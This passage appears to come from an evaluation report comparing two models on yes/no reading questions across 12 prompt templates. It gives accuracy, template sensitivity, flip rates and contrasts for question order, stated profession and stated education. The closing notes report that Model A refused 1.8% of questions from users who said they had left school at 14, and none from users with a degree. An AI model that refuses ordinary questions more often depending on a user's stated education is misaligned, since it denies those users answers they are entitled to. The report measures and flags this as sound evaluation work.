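| Scoring | A fixed rule for one-word replies and a model judge for the rest; refusals and unreadable replies count as wrong |
| Runs | One per item and template, plus four extra runs of 200 items with template 1 |

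**Main results over 12 templates**

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (95% interval) | 82.0% (78.6–85.4) | 81.0% (78.5–83.5) |
| Standard deviation across templates | 4.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Best template | 86% | 83% |
| Worst template | 70% | 79% |
| Templates on which this model led | 9 | 3 |
| Accuracy when the answer is "yes" | 86% | 79% |
| Accuracy when the answer is "no" | 76% | 84% |
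| Yes-rate | 61% | 54% |
| Average flip rate between two templates | 11% | 6% |
| Flip rate between two identical runs | 3% | 2% |

**Separate contrasts: change in accuracy, in points (95% interval)**

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Question first instead of passage first | −2.5 (−3.7 to −1.3) | −0.8 (−1.8 to +0.2) |
| "I'm a doctor" instead of "I'm an architect" | +0.2 (−1.0 to +1.4) | +0.4 (−0.7 to +1.5) |
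| "I left school at 14" instead of "I have a degree" | −3.0 (−4.5 to −1.5) | −0.5 (−1.6 to +0.6) |

We used all 12 templates for the passage-order contrast. For the other two contrasts, we randomly assigned each item one template and kept it for all four openings.

**Notes**

Model A's average is 1 point higher than Model B's, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +4, so we can't tell from this test which model is more accurate. When the question comes first, Model B is ahead by 0.7 points.

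Model A's score of 70% came from template 12, which ends "Settle the question with a yes or a no." A person marked 50 of those replies without seeing the automatic marks, and all 50 marks matched, so a large scoring error is unlikely. Neither model refused or gave an unreadable reply in the main test.

Model A refused 1.8% of questions from users who said they had left school at 14, and none from users who said they had a degree. We chose this comparison before running the test. Anyone planning to offer Model A to the public should investigate this difference first.
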